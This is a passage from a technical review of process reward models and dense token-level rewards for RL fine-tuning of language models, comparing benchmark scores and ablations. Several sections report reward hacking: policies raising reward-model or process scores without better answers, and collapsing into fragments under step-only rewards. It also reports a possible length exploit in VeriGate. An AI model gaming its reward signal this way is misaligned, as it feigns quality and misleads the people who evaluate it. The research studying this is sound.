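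*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compares different kinds of training labels using the same base model. Human step labels gave an average F1 of 56.5. Labels from sampled continuations, which need only the correct final answers, gave 40.1 despite covering more than three times as many solutions. Two versions of EurusPRM, an implicit process reward model, scored about 31.

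Newer implicit models do better. The table gives average F1 on ProcessBench for scorers with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

| Scorer | Base model | Training labels | F1 | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Based Credit | Llama 3.1 8B | Outcomes | 24.7 | Nikulkov |
| Log-ratio, DPO loss | Llama 3.1 8B | Outcomes | 43.2 | Nikulkov |
| Log-ratio, cross-entropy loss | Llama 3.1 8B | Outcomes | 42.8 | Nikulkov |
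| TCRM | Llama 3.1 8B | Outcomes | 44.9 | Nikulkov |
| Log-ratio, DPO loss | Qwen3 8B | Outcomes | 42.4 | Gao and colleagues |
| Q-RM | Qwen3 8B | Outcomes | 45.3 | Gao and colleagues |
| IPVRM | Qwen3 8B | Outcomes | 45.6 | Gao and colleagues |
| Process reward model | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | Human step labels | 56.5 | *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models* |

Step labels may not account for all of the roughly 11-point gap between the step-trained scorer and the best outcome-trained ones, because the step-trained scorer's base model, Qwen2.5-Math, specialises in mathematics and the others don't. The base model matters a great deal. *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llemma 7B, trained on the same human labels, scored only 38.4, below the 8-billion-parameter log-ratio scorers.

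Outcome labels mark a whole solution as good even when it reaches the right answer by wrong reasoning. On such solutions, *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models* found that the two EurusPRM versions located the error 23.5% and 27.4% of the time, against 38.2% for the model trained on human step labels. EurusPRM also gave its lowest score to the last step, which usually contains the answer, in more than 40% of responses, so it was partly scoring final answers.

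Scores on harder comparisons have since risen, mostly because of richer labels and models that write out an analysis before judging. Zhang and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on a stronger model's analyses and on difficult examples from Lightman and colleagues' human-labelled data. It scored 75.8 on ProcessBench in November 2026. o1-mini, a general reasoning model from 2024, scored higher, at 87.9, when asked to find the error. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (September 2026) concluded that step annotations remain particularly important for this benchmark.

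PRMBench covers more kinds of error, such as redundant steps and missing conditions, and has 83,456 step labels on 6,216 problems (*Error Typing for Smarter Rewards*, 2025). The Qwen2.5-Math model with human step labels scores 58.3 on it, and Zhang and colleagues' largest model scores 74.6. Their comparison includes no implicit process reward model on either benchmark. There is also reason for caution about these two PRMBench scores, because the benchmark draws on the dataset of Lightman and colleagues, which was used to train both models. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) excludes such models from its PRMBench results for this reason.

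High scores don't necessarily carry over to harder material. The survey *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (2026) lists a step-trained model with 72 billion parameters that averages 78.3 on ProcessBench. Its F1 score for identifying errors on Hard2Verify is 37.3, although the two benchmarks calculate F1 differently.

### Correct steps and helpful steps

Part of the gap on these benchmarks arises because the human labels mark whether a step is correct, while an advantage measures whether the step raised the response's expected reward.

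Suppose a model has a 60% chance of solving a problem. In one attempt, it makes an arithmetic slip that it usually notices later, and its chance falls to 55%. In another, it correctly begins a long case-by-case argument that it often fails to finish, and its chance falls to 40%. The advantages are −0.05 and −0.20. Both could be exactly right as estimates of how each step changed the chance of success, but any threshold that flags the slip also flags the correct step.

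*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models* attributes part of the weakness of labels from sampled continuations to this mismatch. A correct step often gets a label below 1 because the policy fails later. The best results came from marking a step as wrong only if none of eight continuations reached the correct answer. In a related result, Gao and colleagues found that scoring each step by its own log-ratio located errors better than using the running total, which also includes credit and blame for earlier steps.

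Judging a step accurately can also require seeing the steps that follow it. Zhang and colleagues found that a judge without access to later steps misplaced the first error in 37.6% of cases, often by labeling an exploratory detour as a mistake. Showing it the later steps reduced this to 15.7%. A token's log-ratio depends only on the text up to that token, so later steps cannot affect it.

A low ProcessBench score therefore doesn't prove that a scorer is poor at estimating advantages. To test how well it estimates them, researchers would have to sample many continuations before and after each step and compare the change in success rate with the step's score. Nikulkov ran a related check on TCRM, comparing its scores for unfinished responses with its scores for the finished ones. The errors were larger for shorter prefixes, which leave more of the response undecided.

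## Do denser rewards train better models?

Many methods with token rewards also add a second model or change a response's total reward, and either could explain a gain over the baseline. The clearest evidence comes from experiments that keep each response's total reward fixed and change only how it is divided among tokens.

### Moving the same reward

Zhong and colleagues ran such an experiment on Reinforced Token Optimization (RTO), which runs PPO with a DPO model's log-ratios as token rewards and adds a reward model's score at the end of the response. All versions started from the same fine-tuned Llama-3-8B and trained on UltraFeedback, a preference dataset labelled by an AI model. One version gave each token its own reward, another gave each sentence's combined rewards at the end of that sentence, and a third gave all the rewards at the last token. The table shows win rates in per cent,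 corrected for length on AlpacaEval 2 and for style on Arena-Hard.

| Version | Total reward | When PPO receives it | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTO | DPO scores plus reward model | At each token | 27.0 | 20.3 |
| By sentence | Same | At the end of each sentence | 23.8 | 19.0 |
| Delayed | Same | At the last token | 21.1 | 13.1 |
| Shaping only | Reward model | DPO scores at each token, subtracted again at the end | 27.5 | 19.2 |
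| Plain PPO | A larger reward model | At the last token | 19.5 | 16.2 |

Delaying the reward until the last token lowered the score by 5.9 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 7.2 on Arena-Hard. The difference between token-level and sentence-level rewards is less certain. They are only 1.3 points apart on Arena-Hard, and each AlpacaEval 2 score has a standard error of about 1.5 points from the choice of its 805 questions alone.

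These results suggest that the DPO scores help because they arrive early, as in shaping, rather than because they measure quality better than the reward model. The delayed version, which gives the scores at the end of the response, barely beat plain PPO on one benchmark and lost to it on the other. A better measure should have helped there too. The shaping-only version, which removes the scores from the total, did about as well as RTO, though removing a better measure should have hurt. PPO also did not simply copy the DPO model, which had win rates of only 17.4% and 13.2% on the two benchmarks.

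The gap between 27.5 and 19.5 is harder to interpret, because plain PPO used a reward model with 8 billion parameters and RTO used one with 1 billion. Larger reward models tend to be more accurate, which would favour plain PPO, but the two reward models could differ in other ways. A better baseline would give the small model's score as a reward at the last token. The comparison between RTO and its delayed version doesn't have this problem.

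Zhong and colleagues also found that RTO matched plain PPO with about an eighth of the training data and kept improving with more, while PPO levelled off early. This comparison again involves two different reward models. If the DPO model had already learned from all the preference pairs, RTO needed fewer generated responses but just as many preference labels.

The ablation used only one base model, and language models judged the responses on both benchmarks. SimPO, which needs no reinforcement learning, reached 25.5% on AlpacaEval 2, close to RTO, but its win rate on Arena-Hard was only 14.5%.

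### Does the division have to be accurate?

An early reward could help even if it went to the wrong tokens. Chan and colleagues tested this by comparing their attention-based division of the reward with an equal split across all tokens. GPT-2 wrote positive film reviews, the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J summarised Reddit posts, and a 7-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model answered single questions. Every version used PPO with the same settings and the same total reward. The table gives the average reward over training, with 95% confidence intervals.

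| Task | All at the end | Equal shares | Shares by attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 7.21 ± 0.39 | 6.60 ± 0.19 | 8.32 ± 0.16 |
| Summaries | 9.03 ± 0.13 | 9.03 ± 0.15 | 9.18 ± 0.17 |
| Dialogue | 5.78 ± 0.14 | 6.44 ± 0.06 | 6.55 ± 0.04 |

In dialogue, splitting the reward equally among tokens produced 0.66 of the 0.77-point gain, although equal shares contain no information about which tokens matter. On film reviews, equal shares did worse than a terminal reward, while weighting tokens by attention clearly helped. On summaries, the intervals for all three methods overlap.

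These averages favour methods that learn quickly, even if the final policies are equally good. On film reviews, attention-based training reached ordinary training's highest reward in less than half as many steps, and it also finished higher. In dialogue, an AI judge preferred answers from the model trained with attention-based rewards to those from the ordinarily trained model 69% of the time. Chan and colleagues did not run that comparison for the equal-shares model, so it's unclear how much of the preference depends on attention.

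Splitting the reward equally across tokens did help when the film reviews had to be long. At 140 to 160 tokens, many runs with a terminal reward reached a good policy and then lost it, while every version with token rewards stayed stable. The researchers hadn't searched widely for better settings, so tuning the terminal-reward runs might have prevented some of these failures.

Li and colleagues tested more directly whether training tolerates errors in token rewards. They added random noise to RED's token rewards and adjusted the last one to keep the total unchanged. Even when the noise was as large as the normal variation among a response's token rewards, training on these rewards beat training on a terminal reward. This doesn't show that every way of dividing the reward works. Independent noise averages out over many responses, but a reward model that gives "and" too low a reward in every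 unfinished list makes the same error each time.

The accuracy of token scores matters more for GRPO, which gives every token in a response the same advantage. There is no delay between a token and its reward, so splitting the reward equally among tokens would change nothing. Token scores can improve on GRPO only if they identify which tokens should get more or less credit.

Hu and colleagues found that weighting tokens unevenly can train a better model than weighting them equally, but a worse one if the weights are on the wrong tokens. Their method, Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment, weights tokens by the reward model's gradients. Qwen3-14B-Base trained this way won 49.6% of AlpacaEval comparisons, against 37.4% when trained with GRPO, which weights all tokens in a response equally. When they shuffled the same weights among the tokens of each response, the win rate fell to 32.6%. Using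 only the size of the gradients and ignoring their direction lowered it to 1.5%, below the untrained model's 6.7%.

*Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar control. Its method, MRTPO, is for tasks with several automatic checks. A database query, for example, must have the right format, run without an error and return the right result. The model computes the probabilities of the tokens in its own response with and without the information behind one check, such as the error message or a reference query. MRTPO moves that check's credit towards the tokens whose probabilities change most, keeping the average weight at 1.

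The baseline was GDPO, a version of GRPO that scales each reward separately before adding them. With a 7-billion-parameter model, average accuracy on six query benchmarks rose from 71.6% with GDPO to 73.2%, with standard deviations across training runs of 0.3 and 0.2 points. Shuffling the weights lowered accuracy to 71.0%. When a 1.5-billion-parameter model learned to call software tools, 97% of its outputs had the required format after ten steps, compared with 2% for GDPO, but the final accuracies were close.

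Zhai and colleagues thus show that placing credit accurately helps when the total credit is fixed. They don't show that whole-response labels are enough to find the right tokens, because a reference query contains much more information than a score.

### Higher reward without better answers

A policy can learn to score higher on its reward model without writing better answers. Li and colleagues report both the reward model's score and GPT-4's comparisons of the trained policy with the model before reinforcement learning. The margins below are wins minus losses in those comparisons, in percentage points.

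| Task and base model | Reward, PPO → RED | GPT-4 margin, PPO → RED |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, LLaMA 7B | 1.46 → 3.48 | 2.0 → 39.0 |
| Questions, Llama 3 8B | 3.97 → 5.63 | 12.5 → 13.0 |
| Questions, Qwen2.5 7B | 4.16 → 4.50 | 6.5 → 5.0 |
| Summaries, LLaMA 7B | 0.218 → 0.222 | 15.0 → 33.0 |
| Summaries, Llama 3 8B | 1.88 → 1.99 | 59.5 → 57.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 7B | 0.62 → 1.67 | 31.0 → 44.0 |

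RED raised the reward in all six settings, but GPT-4's margin improved clearly in only three. The sizes of the gains also didn't match. For LLaMA 7B, the reward on summaries hardly rose while the margin more than doubled, and for Llama 3 8B, the margin on questions stayed almost the same despite a large rise in reward.

The gains were less consistent with RLOO, which, like GRPO, compares responses to the same prompt and has no value model. RED raised RLOO's margin on questions from 5.5 to 16.5 but lowered it on summaries from 12.5 to 7.5. Standard RLOO uses only a response's total reward, so moving reward between tokens would make no difference unless the implementation treats tokens separately.

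Another RLOO experiment shows a drawback of optimising harder. The reward combined a helpfulness score with a penalty for harmful content. RED raised the helpfulness score from 1.33 to 2.27, but the share of safe responses fell from 44% to 37%. But with PPO, RED raised or maintained the share of safe responses in all four settings.

### Results from competing teams

Methods for dividing rewards tend to do well in the papers that introduce them and worse in later ones. In Li and colleagues' experiments, Attention Based Credit earned less reward than the corresponding PPO or RLOO baseline in all six comparisons. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, RED, which uses the reward model's scores for unfinished text, had a win rate of 13.2% on AlpacaEval, far below GRPO's 37.4%. P2T, which uses the reward model's gradients, had a win rate of 36.4%, no improvement on GRPO.

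Each of these comparisons comes from a team promoting its own method, and tuning may explain part of the difference. RED's poor result also fits Nikulkov's finding that ordinary reward models perform close to chance when comparing half-finished responses. GRPO lacks the value model that PPO can use to partly correct for errors in such scores.

The gains of Hu and colleagues' method over GRPO depend on the starting model. The table gives raw AlpacaEval win rates and, for their method, the standard deviation over three runs.

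| Starting model | GRPO | Gradient-based weights |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 37.4 | 49.6 ± 1.1 |
| Qwen3-14B-Instruct | 72.8 | 73.7 ± 1.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Base | 9.7 | 12.6 ± 0.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 21.6 | 27.1 ± 1.3 |

For the strongest starting model, the gain is smaller than the variation between runs. Both methods used the same training settings, which makes the comparison fair, but those settings may not have been the best for GRPO. The weighting method also has an extra setting that limits how much weight a token can receive. On Qwen3-14B-Base, the win rate ranged from 41.5% to 49.6% across the three limits tried, and even the lowest beat GRPO. The win rates aren't corrected for length, but longer answers probably don't explain the gains, at least for Llama-3.1-8B-Base, where the weighting method produced shorter responses than GRPO late in training (498 tokens against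 605).

SCAR, which uses Shapley values to divide the score among parts of a response, has had similar results. Cao and colleagues reported that models trained with SCAR learned faster and reached a higher reward than those trained ordinarily or with Attention Based Credit on sentiment, summarisation and instruction following. When a competing team later compared its own method with SCAR, a reward model scored the team's method higher only slightly more often (46% to 44%, with the rest ties).

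### Tokens or sentences?

The competing method, S2T-RLHF, divides the score among sentences and then among tokens. Chen and colleagues trained Gemma-2-9B on preferences about helpful and harmless behaviour, using ordinary PPO and three versions of their method. One version varied the credit only between sentences, another only between tokens, and the third varied it between both.

The full method ended with the highest reward, followed by the token-only version, the sentence-only version and ordinary PPO. Zhong and colleagues found the same order for token-level rewards, sentence-level rewards and a single reward at the end of the response. But early in training, the sentence-only version earned more reward than the token-only version while staying closer to the reference policy. The token-only version was also more likely to become unstable under aggressive settings, such as high learning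 rates.

Chen and colleagues conclude that finer credit is not always better, because a score for a whole response is too noisy to divide precisely. Their results support this for the early phase and for risky settings, but with ordinary settings, token-level credit still finished ahead of sentence-level credit.

With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the full method beat ordinary PPO by 53% to 36.5%, Attention Based Credit by 51.5% to 38%, and SCAR by 48% to 43%. It also beat the sentence-only version by 54.5% to 35% and the token-only version by 49% to 42%. With a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the judge, its margins over all three rival methods were smaller, and the token-only version did slightly worse against it than the sentence-only version did. The choice between sentences and tokens therefore affects the final answers less, and less consistently, than it affects stability.

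### Scorers that change the total reward

Scorers trained on whole-response labels have produced larger gains, but they usually change the total reward a response receives. Chen and colleagues compared their token scorer, Q-RM, with an ordinary outcome reward model on mathematics. Training with Q-RM raised the average share of problems solved at the first attempt by 5.9 percentage points with PPO and by 4.7 with REINFORCE, a simple policy-gradient algorithm. Against an earlier token-level scorer, the gains were 4.6 points with PPO and 5.7 with REINFORCE.

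On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, training with Q-RM converged 12 times faster than training with the outcome reward model. These gains could come from better scoring rather than from denser rewards. Separating the two effects would require adding up Q-RM's token scores and giving the total as a reward at the last token, as Zhong and colleagues did with the DPO scores.

PRIME has the same ambiguity. Cui and colleagues reported that it reached the training reward of an outcome-only version in 40% of the steps, and that its final reward was 6.9% higher. If updating the scorer is the only extra time PRIME needs per step, it still reaches the same reward in about half the time. But PRIME adds its token scores to the outcome reward, so the two versions differ in total reward as well as in when the reward is given.

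Process reward models trained on step labels can show how much the placement of rewards matters. In *PRPO*, Ding, Lv and colleagues (2026) used one to score segments of mathematical solutions and added these scores to GRPO's outcome-based advantage. They also tested a simpler method that adds the average segment score to the outcome, so every token in a solution still gets the same advantage. The table gives percentage accuracy on 500 MATH problems.

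| Reward | Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome only (GRPO) | 61.2 | 69.8 |
| Outcome plus average segment score | 64.0 | 71.0 |
| Outcome plus separate segment scores (PRPO) | 64.4 | 72.0 |

On the smaller model, the average accounts for 2.8 of the 3.2 points gained. The step scores seem to help mostly because they contain information that the final answer lacks, even when they are averaged. With 500 problems, each accuracy has a standard error of about two points, so the results in the table are too noisy to establish any advantage from giving each segment its own score. The process reward model also increased the time per training step from 47 to 81 seconds.

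How the method cuts a solution into segments matters much more. PRPO cuts where the model is most uncertain about the next token. When Ding and colleagues cut at random places, the smaller model's accuracy fell from 64.4% to 2.4%, and with equal-length segments it fell to 29.8%. Dense rewards can therefore ruin training even when a good model produces them, much as misplaced weights did in Hu and colleagues' experiment.

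### When policies exploit dense scores

A policy can learn to exploit errors in step scores. Ding and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on process scores alone, and its responses grew shorter until they were meaningless fragments. They attribute the collapse to early steps with below-average scores. Training makes those steps less likely even when they lead to a good solution, and one high score later can't make up for many low ones before it.

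Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026), in *VeriGate*, observed a different failure. They combined a process reward model's step scores into one reward per solution and trained on it instead of on whether the answer was correct. The process scores rose during training, but the share of correct answers stayed flat. The process reward model's scores were also less reliable on harder problems, where it gave many correct solutions low scores.

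Their remedy, VeriGate, uses process scores only when all sampled answers to a prompt are wrong, and otherwise behaves exactly like GRPO. When all the answers are wrong, GRPO gives each of them an advantage of zero, so the model learns nothing from the outcome reward. This happened on 45.6% of MATH prompts with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and on 39.9% after one pass through the training data. VeriGate improved average accuracy over six benchmarks by about 20% for this model and 12% for one with 7 billion parameters.

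Redistribution can't replace the process scores on these prompts. Dividing a reward of zero among tokens gives either zeros or numbers that cancel out, so the total still doesn't favour any response. Progress requires new information about the steps, which VeriGate gets from a model already trained on step labels.

VeriGate credits each step with the sum of its own score and all later ones, then standardises these sums within the group. Agrawal and colleagues prove that shifting all the sums by the same amount leaves the advantages unchanged, and they present this as protection against exploitation. But if a policy learns to raise every step score by 0.1, the first step's sum rises by 2.0 in a 20-step solution and by only 0.5 in a 5-step one. The theorem doesn't cover unequal shifts like these, so longer solutions could still gain an unearned advantage.

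Dense scores can also improve a model too little to justify the extra computation, as in the earlier GRPO test that estimated step rewards by sampling continuations. The methods of Hu and colleagues and of Zhai and colleagues avoid this sampling by reusing models that training already runs. MRTPO, for example, makes each training step 10–20% longer.

### Recovered rewards against real step-level feedback

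A direct test of how far recovered rewards close the gap would train the same model on the same prompts three times. One run would use a terminal reward, the second would use token or step rewards recovered from whole-response labels, and the third would use real step-level feedback. If $S$ is the quality of the resulting policy, the share of the gap that recovered rewards close is

$$\frac{S_{\text{recovered}} - S_{\text{terminal}}}{S_{\text{step}} - S_{\text{terminal}}}.$$

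None of the experiments above includes all three runs under matched conditions. Most compare recovered rewards only with a terminal reward, which gives the numerator but not the denominator. Zhong and colleagues' gain of 5.9 points, for example, could be most of the gain that step-level feedback would produce or only a small part of it.

The Q-RM experiments come closest to comparing scores recovered from whole-response labels with real step-level feedback. On MATH, training with Q-RM converged 11 times faster than training with a step-level process reward model. This is only weak evidence that the recovered scores are better, because a process reward model may have learned from noisy automatic labels and is an imperfect substitute for that feedback even when people provide the labels. Faster convergence also doesn't show which method produces the better final policy.

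In 2023, Wu and colleagues tested fine-grained human feedback against preference comparisons for long answers to questions. Annotators either marked the errors in a response or compared whole responses, and both tasks took about the same time. The researchers trained one policy on reward models fitted to the marked errors and another on a reward model fitted to the comparisons. Human evaluators found fewer errors of every type in the first policy's answers. This suggests that fine-grained human feedback has an advantage for a similar amount of annotation time, but the policies differed in the content of their labels and the number of reward models as well as in reward density. The researchers also didn't test dividing the preference model's score among tokens, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the advantage that would have recovered.

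The toxicity experiment would be easy to extend, because the same detector can score a whole text or each sentence in it. A third policy could be trained on token rewards recovered only from the whole-text scores. Comparing it with the policies trained on whole-text scores and on sentence scores would show where its performance falls between theirs.

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman et al., 2022) suggests that the benefit of denser rewards depends on what one measures. It compared outcome-based and step-based supervision on school mathematics. The two led to similar rates of wrong final answers, and outcome labels were cheaper. But avoiding faulty reasoning behind correct answers required either step-based supervision or a reward model that imitated it. A reward model trained only on final answers could imitate it to a considerable extent,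 because it learned to recognise correct steps.

That result is encouraging for recovered rewards, but school mathematics is a favourable case because a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer. The result also means that recovered rewards could match step-level feedback on final accuracy, the measure used in most of the mathematics experiments above, while the policy's reasoning remained worse.

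Recovered rewards are least likely to match step-level feedback on tasks where the starting model almost never succeeds. In Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu's experiment on such prompts, only training with true process rewards made progress. If every response is labelled a failure, the labels contain no information about which steps were right. A scorer trained on outcomes from easier prompts might still help if it gave good steps higher scores on the harder ones.
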